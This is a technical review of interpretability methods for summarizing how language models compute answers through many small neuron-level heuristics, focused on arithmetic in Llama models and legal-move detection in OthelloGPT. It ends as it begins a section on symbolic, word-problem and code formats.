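# Methods for summarizing computation that a language model spreads over hundreds of partial heuristics

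## What a summary of many small mechanisms has to do

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's output in terms of the internal parts that produce it. At each step, a language model outputs a token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a short number. Researchers would like to find a compact procedure that produces each token, but they often find hundreds of small parts instead. Each part follows a rough rule and slightly raises or lowers the scores of some tokens, and the answer appears only when these contributions are added together. A list of several hundred contributions can be complete and still explain very little to a reader. So researchers sort the parts into groups, name the groups, and describe how the groups together produce the answer. Their methods differ a good deal, including in what information they discard.

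### From neurons to token scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its output to the existing vectors, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the earlier blocks have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

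The MLP's output is itself a sum. The block multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function, which gives a few thousand numbers. Each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron also has a fixed output vector, which no prompt changes. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the layer, leaving out constant terms, as

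MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where mᵢ is the activation of neuron i on the input x and vᵢ is its output vector. The small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so about 36,000 such terms enter the running sum at every position. Only a few of them are large on any one input.

To make a prediction, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector e_w for each token w in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its score before the softmax exponentiates all the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Dot products distribute over sums, so neuron i adds mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ) to the logit of w, if one ignores what later layers do with its output. The factor e_w · vᵢ is the same for every prompt and determines which tokens the neuron promotes, while the activation mᵢ determines how strongly it promotes them on a given prompt. A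 contribution of 0.5 multiplies a token's probability relative to other tokens by only about 1.65, but twenty such contributions multiply it by about 22,000.

The factor e_w · vᵢ also helps us interpret a neuron. The logit lens takes the dot product of the neuron's output vector with every token's vector and ranks the tokens by the result. It works on any vector in the residual stream. For one output vector in GPT-2, the top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and for another they include "which", "whose" and "whom". Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled vectors. In GPT-2, the students could tie 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. For the output of a whole layer, the share was only about 12%, excluding function words and punctuation. Adding the output vectors together produces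 the model's answer but also makes it harder to interpret, which is a problem for anyone who wants a summary.

The lens can also fail for output vectors that matter mainly to neurons in later layers, because their token lists may mean nothing. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that neurons responding to only one of the two numbers in a sum often have output vectors that carry information for later processing and do not directly favor the result.

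### Neurons, features and interventions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore study features as well as neurons. Features are learned directions meant to stand for one concept each. A sparse autoencoder finds them by learning to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary in which only a few entries are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, defines a transcoder, which also keeps few entries active but learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer's computation. In this report, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

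In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers as well as their own. They use it to draw attribution graphs, which map the influences between features on a single prompt and often hold hundreds of nodes even after pruning. When their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLP layers, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that such a transcoder can produce the right outputs while representing a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step contributions. A researcher could then find many shallow rules that the transcoder created and the original model doesn't use.

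Plain neurons now look like better units of analysis than earlier comparisons suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form almost completely, and the same number of sparse-autoencoder features did no better. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neuron activations, which makes the necessary set about a hundred times larger on this test. A small set is easier to summarize, though the individual neurons may still be hard to interpret.

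To find out what a unit does, researchers can ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts, and then see what changes. Using the average disrupts the rest of the network less, since zero may be a value it rarely receives.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues run a model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =", store one component's activation, and substitute it for the same component's activation when the model runs on "226 − 68 =". If probability then shifts from 158 toward 38, the component matters to the answer.

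Steering means multiplying activations or adding to them to change the output in a chosen way. Geva and colleagues raised the weights of 10 output vectors in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. Successful steering shows what a unit can do, which may be more than it does in ordinary use.

Faithfulness is the share of the model's behavior that a chosen part reproduces when researchers ablate everything else. The usual formula is

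faithfulness = (score of the part − score of nothing) / (score of the whole − score of nothing)

where "nothing" is the model with all its components ablated. Say the whole model scores 10 on some measure of the right answer, the fully ablated one 2, and the chosen part alone 8. Its faithfulness is then 6/8, or 0.75. The figure depends on the measure. Nikankin and colleagues use the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit, while Arora and colleagues use the gap between the right and the wrong verb form, so a 0.9 from one group is not comparable with a 0.9 from the other. Arora and colleagues also run the reverse test, which they call completeness: ablate the part and see whether the remainder can still do the task. If it can, the model has a second mechanism that the chosen part leaves out.

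### One algorithm or many rules

The classic case of a good short explanation comes from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. They then worked out how it does so:

1. The network turns each input, a and b, into sines and cosines at five frequencies w.
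2. It combines them by the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and by the matching identity for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum when c is correct, and adds the results over the five frequencies. At the correct c all five waves peak together. Elsewhere they largely cancel.

Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each closely fit a simple formula in one frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, accuracy did not change. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the logits, the network's error fell. This answer is also a sum of many contributions, but a few lines can summarize hundreds of neurons because the contributions are all instances of one formula. The network was tiny and had a single task, and Nanda and colleagues warned that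 larger models use larger and more numerous circuits.

General-purpose language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less neatly. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it. They call each neuron's rule a heuristic and the unordered collection of these rules a "bag of heuristics".

An invented example shows how a bag of heuristics can compute 226 − 68. Suppose three rules apply, and each gives one vote to every answer that fits it.

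| Rule | 158 | 148 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Together, the three rules rank 158 above 148 and 157, although none of them subtracts 68 from 226. The first uses only the rough sizes of the two numbers, the second only the fact that both are even, and the third only their last digits. Three rules are too few to single out 158, since 168 and 178 also fit all of them. A fourth rule, "result between 140 and 160", gives 158 four votes and every other number at most three. In a real model the votes are unequal, because each is an activation times a fixed score, and many units may follow nearly the same rule.

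The line between an algorithm and a bag of rules is less sharp than the two cases suggest, because it depends partly on the level at which someone describes the model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that do much of the addition, even for questions like "what month is six months after August?", where the model first computes 14 and then converts it to February. The neurons fall into clusters that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and within a cluster the weighted output vectors add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum modulo that period. A neuron of period 2 looks on its own like a rule about odd and even results, and ablating the two neurons of that period moves probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity, as one would expect from losing such a rule. But when the other clusters are taken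 into account, the same neuron is one term in a calculation similar to the one in Nanda's network.

### The three parts of a summary

Any summary of such a mechanism assigns units to groups, labels each group, and describes how the groups combine. In the voting example, the assignment is a list of the units behind each rule, the labels are the rules as worded in the table, and the description is that votes add. Any one of the three can be wrong while the other two are right.

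A summary can assign a unit to the wrong group. If a researcher looks mostly at prompts whose answer is 158, they might file a unit for "ends in 8" under "between 150 and 180". Ablating that group will then damage 216 − 68 = 148, a result outside the range on the label. Automatic grouping can also misplace units. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched ten million prompts for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter together. Their groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. But each run of the grouping algorithm puts every neuron into exactly one group, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may belong to several mechanisms. A run can therefore separate neurons that work together.

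A label can be wrong even when the group it describes is good. Suppose the units labeled "result is even" respond only when both operands are even. The label would seem correct on 226 − 68, but the units would not respond on 225 − 67, which also equals 158. A faithfulness score cannot detect this error because it depends on which units the researcher keeps, not on what the group is called. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to describe their groups, and they warn that its labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

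A summary's claim about how units combine needs checking, although it is the easiest to take for granted because the MLP's output is a sum. Later layers and the softmax are not linear, and units can back each other up. The clearest measurements come from inside single groups. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that favor words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". With nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers ablated, these six keep the model's prediction almost intact, with a divergence from the original probabilities of 0.06, where zero means no change. Removing any one of the six leaves the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raises it to 4.56. Adding up the six separate effects would wrongly suggest that the group hardly matters. In a different group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raises the divergence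 from 0.05 to 7.37, so researchers have to measure how units combine case by case.

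## Sorting arithmetic neurons by the numbers they respond to

One way to summarize a bag of heuristics is to list candidate rules and classify each neuron by the ones it follows. Arithmetic suits this method because each prompt contains only two numbers and an operator, so a researcher can run the model on every pair of small numbers and see exactly when a neuron fires. Nikankin and colleagues did this with four models that had no extra training on arithmetic. On average, Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B answer 95% and 88% of the problems correctly, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, answer 43% and 37%. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B.

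### Finding the neurons that matter

Each prompt has four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=", with both numbers between 0 and 300. The Llama3 models have a separate token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so they must produce the answer in one step. Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, 100 per operator for the search and another 100 for evaluation.

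They then patched one component at a time, using its activation from a random prompt with a different answer. Let r be the right answer and r′ the other prompt's answer, and let P and P* be the model's probabilities before and after patching. The component's effect is

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

The first fraction grows as the other answer becomes more likely, and the second grows as the right answer becomes less likely. Suppose patching cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.005. The fractions are then 4 and 1, so the effect is 2.5. Because both fractions measure relative change, the tiny gain for 38 counts four times as much as the large loss for 158, and a component can score highly even when patching it doesn't come close to changing the answer. This weighting doesn't seem to explain the results, since Nikankin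 and colleagues found the same leading components when they used logits instead of probabilities.

The components with large effects form a simple circuit. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the "=" sign, and the MLP layers from the middle of the model onward work out the answer there. Three of these heads matter for every operator, and each copies just one token. Addition, subtraction and division need only six heads each, while multiplication needs 20. The first MLP layer picks out simple properties of each number that later neurons can build on. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8.

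When average activations replaced everything outside the circuit, faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators. The score depends on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a value below 1 on any prompt means that another token has a higher logit than the correct answer. An average of 0.96 could come from a few bad failures or many narrow ones, so it doesn't mean that the circuit answers 96% of the prompts correctly.

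Nikankin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the residual stream at each layer and position to find where the answer first appears. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onward, which left 16 layers of MLP neurons to examine. Patching these neurons one by one showed that very few have a sizable effect. For each operator, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5% of the layer, or 3,200 neurons in total) were enough for high faithfulness when the other neurons in those layers were fixed at their average activations.

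In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse test on addition in the same model, with a tenth as many neurons. Setting the 320 most important neurons to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. So a small set of neurons can be nearly enough for the task, and removing an even smaller set can make the model fail at it.

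The important neurons differ between operators, so Nikankin and colleagues treat the operators as four separate circuits. They report that roughly 45% of each operator's neurons are unique to it, but their own overlap figures point to a lower number. For an average pair of operators, the shared neurons make up 54% of the two sets combined. With 3,200 neurons in each set, about 2,240 are shared, or 70% of each set. On average, then, no more than about 30% of an operator's neurons can be unique to it. Many neurons are therefore important for several operators, and they may follow a different rule for each.

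### From an activation map to a label

The classifier takes one neuron and one candidate rule at a time. It compares the prompts on which the neuron does most with the prompts that the rule predicts. Take neuron 2850 in layer 29 and the rule "the result is between 150 and 180", for addition:

1. Record the neuron's activation at the "=" sign for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. This gives a map of about 90,000 cells, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds to a range of sums shows up as a diagonal band, and a neuron that responds to the first number alone shows up as stripes.
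2. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's output vector to get a score for every number token. Fill a second map with the score of the correct answer in each cell, so that 1 + 150 and 2 + 149 both get the score of "151".
3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell. Each product estimates how much the neuron adds to the logit of the right answer on that prompt.
4. Count the prompts that fit the rule. About 5,100 pairs have a sum between 150 and 180, so take the 5,100 prompts with the highest products.
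5. Count how many of these prompts also fit the rule, and divide by 5,100. If the result is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

The second and third steps apply only to what Nikankin and colleagues call direct heuristics. A neuron of this kind responds to a pattern in the result, and its output vector favors results that fit that pattern. For example, neuron 9988 in layer 30 responds in multiplication when the operands and the result are multiples of 13. The ten numbers its output vector favors most are all multiples of 13, including 585, 936 and 546.

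Neurons that respond to a single operand, and often feed into later layers, implement indirect heuristics. The classifier labels them from their activation maps alone. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 fires on additions with small operands, but the tokens it promotes most, which include 922, 169 and 873, show no obvious pattern. Its label describes when it fires but not how it affects the answer. A description of the computation as rules that directly promote answers is incomplete for such neurons.

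Nikankin and colleagues listed the rule types after looking at many activation maps. Most types have adjustable settings, and the classifier tests each setting as a separate rule.

| Rule type | What it describes | Settings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result | Widths of 10, 30, 50 and 100 (2, 10 and 100 in division), with overlaps | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result | Divisors 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15 | Result is a multiple of 8 |
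| Digit pattern | An operand or the result | Three digits, some of which may be left open | Operand has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal operands | Both operands | None | In subtraction, favors the answer 0 |
| Several results | The result, in division only | Two to four unrelated values | Result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Remainders after division by 10 or 100 are missing from the second row because digit patterns already cover them.

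Of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91% fit at least one label. Nikankin and colleagues could see no clear pattern in the activation maps of the others.

### How much a label means

A neuron can have several labels, since the classifier tests each rule separately. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 has three for addition: a result between 240 and 270, a result between 250 and 300, and a 5 in the tens place. Its top tokens are 254, 255, 253 and 256, so all three labels seem to describe a single peak in the mid-250s. Such cases appear to be common. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same classifier to neurons that also matter in word problems and code. For plain addition in Llama-3-8B, its counts add up to about 2,300 labels on roughly 600 labeled neurons, or nearly four each. The number of rules the neurons match is therefore a poor guide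 to how many different things they do.

The threshold is also fairly loose. An overlap of 0.6 allows up to 40% of the neuron's strongest prompts to not fit the rule. Because both lists of prompts have the same length, up to 40% of the prompts that fit the rule can also be missing from the neuron's list. How loose the threshold is depends on the rule. A neuron with random activations would have an expected overlap equal to the share of all prompts that fit the rule. That share is about 6% for sums between 150 and 180, which makes 0.6 a demanding standard, but about 50% for "the first operand is even".

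A broad rule can give a neuron the wrong label. Suppose a neuron responds only when the first operand is a multiple of 4, and its activation is random noise otherwise. To test the label "even", the classifier takes the half of all prompts with the highest activations. Half of these have a multiple of 4 as the first operand, which is always even. The other half are a random sample of the remaining prompts, a third of which have an even first operand. The overlap with the even prompts is therefore about 0.67, and the neuron gets the label "even", though it doesn't respond to 2, 6 or 10.

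Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, so they chose 0.6 by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand. They report no test of the classifier on randomly chosen neurons. Without that baseline, the 91% figure is hard to judge, because a long enough list of rules will fit many neurons that play no part in arithmetic.

Coverage also varies a lot with the neurons and the menu. Naganna and colleagues could label all 733 of their multiplication neurons, but only 594 of 784 for addition and 424 of 768 for division. Du and colleagues tried the overlap method on their 320 addition neurons with a much shorter menu, which contained only rules about a single digit of the result, such as "ends in 6", and could label only 66. Yet a linear classifier that read the activations of all 320 neurons together could identify each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. Many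 of the unlabeled neurons may still carry information about the digits that doesn't show up in a list of each neuron's strongest prompts.

### Removing the neurons behind one rule

A label should predict which prompts suffer when the neurons behind it stop working. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took one rule at a time and set the activations of all its neurons to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and, as a control, on 100 that don't. The model had answered all these prompts correctly before. Averaged over the rules for each operator, accuracy after the removal was:

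| Operator | Prompts that fit the rule | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

Nikankin and colleagues report that accuracy on fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The comparison with the other prompts is more informative, because any removal may do some general damage. The gap between the columns is 30 points for addition and 24 for subtraction, but 13 for division and 9 for multiplication. So the labels predict the damage well for addition and subtraction, and much less well for division and multiplication.

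Accuracy falls on prompts that don't fit the rule, probably in part because neurons have several labels. Removing every neuron labeled "ends in 8" also removes some that support answers between 150 and 180.

Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why so many fitting prompts survive. Some neurons don't respond to every prompt their label covers, which the 0.6 threshold allows. Also, several rules support each answer, so removing one often leaves the answer unchanged. In the invented vote on 226 − 68, 158 still beats 148 and 157 without the rule "result is even".

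The experiment supports the grouping of neurons more than the exact wording of the labels. If neurons labeled "result between 150 and 180" also respond to results up to 200, the label would still pass the experiment, and only prompts with results from 181 to 200 would reveal the error.

### Removing the neurons that match one prompt

If an answer depends on several rules at once, removing all of them should do more harm than removing one. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ran a second knockout experiment on individual prompts. They used the two operands and the correct result to list every rule that a prompt fits. They then removed the neurons that had scored highest on those rules, up to a set number per layer, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules do not fit the prompt.

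Removing the matching neurons, up to about 80 per layer in Llama3-8B and 160 in Llama3-70B, did far more damage. This is the best evidence in the paper for the bag of heuristics. It shows that a researcher can use the labels to find neurons that a given answer depends on, without patching the model on that prompt.

The control is weaker than it looks, though, because the classifier labels neurons by their activations. Neurons whose labels fit a prompt will tend to be active on it, while the others will often have activations near zero, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how active the neurons were, whatever their labels. A fairer control would remove neurons that are equally active on the prompt but have labels that don't fit it.

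The steering experiment by Du and colleagues partly addresses this worry because it changes the answer to a chosen value instead of just making it wrong. They used their linear classifier to rank neurons by their importance for each digit. To change a final 6 to a 7, for example, they set the 50 most important neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activations on prompts whose answers end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, the change worked 81.4% of the time in the units place and 68.1% of the time in the tens place.

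General damage couldn't produce the intended digit so often. But the success rate ranged from 95.2% (turning a final 0 into a 2) to 29.9% (turning it into a 4). Du and colleagues also chose their neurons by learned weights rather than by overlap. Their result is good evidence that small groups of neurons control particular digits, but only indirect evidence for the labels that Nikankin and colleagues assigned.

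### Wrong answers and earlier stages of training

A good summary should also help explain the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues considered that a prompt might match too few heuristic neurons, or that the matching neurons might give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong.

The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, which counts against the idea that the bag of heuristics is too small. But when Nikankin and colleagues added up the neurons' direct contributions to the right answer's logit, the total was slightly higher for the correct prompts. Someone who had only the list of labels would have guessed that the model would do better on the prompts it failed, because more rules matched them. To predict errors, a summary has to include how strongly each neuron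 fires and how much it favors the answer.

The explanation is still incomplete. The advantage was slight and the samples were small. The sum leaves out the effects that indirect heuristics have through later layers. It also leaves out competition from wrong answers close to the right one, which can satisfy many of the same rules. A better test would compare the support for the right answer with the support for the answer the model gave.

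Nikankin and colleagues also studied how the rules develop during training. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, and classified its neurons at regular intervals from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. Step 23,000 is the first checkpoint at which the model does reasonably well at arithmetic. Some of the neurons labeled at the final step already had the same labels at step 23,000, and their share grew steadily during training.

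Each checkpoint also had labeled neurons that later lost their labels. To see how much these mattered, Nikankin and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all the heuristic neurons and once with only those that kept their labels to the end. The neurons that kept their labels accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution.

Nikankin and colleagues then repeated the knockout by prompt at each checkpoint. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero every time, while removing random heuristic neurons lowered it much less. On their project page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely at any of these stages.

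That conclusion rests on a model that is bad at arithmetic. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions right, 27% of multiplications and only 4% of subtractions. It gets 75% of divisions right, but in about half of the division prompts the first number is smaller than the second, so the answer is 0. The knockouts use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so for subtraction they cover a small and perhaps unusual subset of the problems. A model that does arithmetic well could develop differently. The results also can't rule out an earlier mechanism that had faded by step 23,000.

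### Rules chosen by eye and numbers stored as single tokens

One of the two main limits that Nikankin and colleagues name is that people chose the rule types by looking at activation maps, so the method can find only patterns someone thought to include. Neurons without a label may follow rules that nobody recognized. The choice of available ranges can also distort labels. A neuron that fires when the second operand is between 105 and 205 is labeled "100 to 200" because that is the nearest available range.

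A more basic risk is that the labels hide how the neurons work together, even if each label is accurate. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suggest that many of these heuristics belong to larger groups, each of which computes one digit of the answer. A neuron that responds to results leaving a remainder of 4 after division by 5 may be tracking the units digit, since such results always end in 4 or 9. A neuron that responds to results between 200 and 290 may be tracking the hundreds digit.

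To find the groups, Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations distinguish the additions at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 from 4 + 3. They then ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with the last digit from the second problem. In their main set of additions, this kind of swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

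When Baeumel and colleagues inspected the top neurons in each group, they found many patterns like those in the bag of heuristics, usually in the expected group. For example, a neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They describe this comparison as small and preliminary. Their groups are also very large, covering on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues kept. But if they are right, the heuristics are not an "unordered" collection. The clusters with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that Feucht and colleagues found would also give the collection more structure, as would the trigonometric account that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

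Nikankin and colleagues name tokenization as the other limit. All four of their models store multi-digit numbers as single tokens, while the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits. A model that reads and writes one digit at a time might therefore work differently.

Baeumel and colleagues studied one such model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. It answers 347 + 231 by writing 5, then 7, then 8, so at the first step it needs only the hundreds digit and any carry into it. At that step, 70–90% of the neurons in each of the later layers were sensitive to the hundreds digits. The group sensitive to the tens digits was large in only a few layers, where it may help detect a carry. They found no neurons sensitive to the units digits. A rule such as "the result ends in 8" would not be useful until two steps later. Sorting Gemma's neurons in the same way would require separate activation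 maps for each digit the model writes.

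## Rules for neurons in other tasks and formats

Short arithmetic prompts are an easy case for labeling neurons. To be more widely useful, the method should also work on tasks with far more possible inputs, and a neuron's label should still apply when someone words the same problem differently. The best evidence on other tasks comes from a board game, and the best on wording comes from sums that researchers rewrote as word problems and Python code.

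### Board patterns in OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change sides. OthelloGPT is a small transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on lists of random legal moves. It never receives a picture of the board, yet over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. A linear classifier can predict from the model's residual stream whether each square is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece. So the model seems to compute the state of the board first and then the legal moves.

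Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for neurons that follow rules in both steps. For neuron 421 in layer 1 (the count starts at 0), they found this rule:

If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold pieces, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

The rule makes sense because a player who moves to A4 has often just captured B4 and C4 against a piece on D4. A neuron in layer 0 supplies part of the condition by suppressing neuron 421 when B4 is empty. But neuron 421 responds to pieces on B4 and C4 regardless of who owns them, so it sometimes marks the wrong owner, and the model's representation of the board is then correct only in later layers. The rule covers only these squares, so the same kind of capture elsewhere on the board needs other neurons.

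The search was more systematic for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as an on/off detector and compared it with these patterns on 60,000 positions. They scored the match by F1, which is high only if the neuron is on in nearly every position with one of the patterns and off in nearly all others. For 610 neurons, F1 was above 0.99 for a set of patterns that all make the same move legal. This is a much stricter standard than the overlap of 0.6 used for arithmetic.

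Those 610 neurons are less than 4% of the model's 16,384. Yet such neurons in layers 4 to 6 matched 75.2% of the patterns at the same standard, and 90.6% of the patterns had a match when the researchers included all neurons and lowered the cutoff to 0.9. A set of rules can therefore look much more complete when measured by the share of patterns matched than by the share of neurons covered.

Ablation showed that the neurons affect the output. In layers 3 to 6, ablating a pattern neuron lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of the other squares by only 0.03%. In the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15%. Neurons there fire on the same kind of pattern but lower the move's score, perhaps to even out the probabilities, since training on random games rewards giving every legal move the same chance. A label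 that describes only when a neuron fires may therefore not show whether the neuron makes the answer more or less likely.

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the model relies on many independent rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. A reader objected in a comment on the post that a compact algorithm might look like many independent rules when a network runs it in parallel. An ordinary program finds legal moves with a few nested loops that repeat one check for each square and direction. A transformer has to make those checks side by side, so you can't tell from any single neuron that they all come from one loop. On this view, a list of rules amounts to an algorithm if a short description can generate it. The rules for legal moves meet this test, because the one-sentence rule of Othello generates all 1,036 patterns. Neuron 421 is harder to fit into such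 a description because its rule is sometimes wrong.

### Learning the rules instead of listing them

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used an algorithm to find the rules in the same model. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about a position. The questions can be about any square, the latest move and the pieces it flipped. The paths that lead to high activations give the neuron's rule. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

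Because a tree predicts an activation, Singh and colleagues could substitute its output for the real one. When they did so for the well-described neurons of whole layers at once, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Fixing the same neurons at their average activations made accuracy drop sharply. They left out the last layer, where simple rules fit poorly. Unlike the arithmetic knockouts, this substitution also tests whether the rules state the right conditions, because a tree with a wrong condition would produce wrong activations.

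They also tested whether the neurons behind one pattern matter only for that pattern. For example, a move to H3 may be legal because of a diagonal or a row. For each square, they zeroed the neurons whose trees respond to one such pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern makes the move legal with positions where only a different one does. Across all 60 playable squares, the move lost at least nine tenths of its probability in 29% of the positions with the pattern, compared with 9% of the others. When they excluded the squares near the center, the figures were 34% and 8%. The neurons are fairly specific, but the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the model must have other ways to recognize that the move is legal.

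Rules have done worse at explaining how the model keeps track of the board. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) defined a rule for each combination of an end square, a direction and a number of pieces to flip. Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation was clearly higher when the rule applied. At each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied, set the others to their averages, and checked whether the model still flipped the same pieces. The model did no better than with every neuron ablated, except in later layers, where the rules matched so many neurons that a large number were kept.

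Maar calls this only mild evidence against the bag of heuristics, because the experiment covered one kind of rule, the standard for assigning neurons may have been too loose, and the code could contain a bug. The experiment was also a harder test than ablation, since the matching neurons had to do the task without the others. Still, the result fits Singh and colleagues' finding that neurons with clear rules cluster in layers 5 and 6, where the model picks legal moves.

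Learned features may suit rules better than neurons do, at least in early layers. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained transcoders on a model of 6-by-6 Othello and fitted decision trees to their features. The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features had a tree with an F1 score above 0.99, compared with only 1.8% in the last layer. Letting 100 trees vote on each feature helped little, so Zhang concludes that the trees are limited mainly because the list of facts lacks the concepts that some features stand for.

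Zhang also tested some labels by changing the activations of the labeled features. One feature was labeled "the latest move is 32" and another "the latest move is 18", where the numbers stand for squares. As expected from the labels, swapping the two features' activations raised the probability of the one move that is legal only after 18 from 0.05% to 14.1%, and lowered the probability of the moves legal only after 32 from 12.7% to 0.2%. But all six of Zhang's interventions come from a single game, so they don't show how often labels succeed like this.

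### The same sums as symbols, words and code

Language models often solve a problem in one form and fail in another. Llama-3-8B gets 97% of multiplications right in Python, 75% in plain symbols and 65% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues investigated whether such gaps arise because the model uses different neurons for each format. They studied this model and two smaller Llama-3 models, with about 3 billion and 1 billion parameters.

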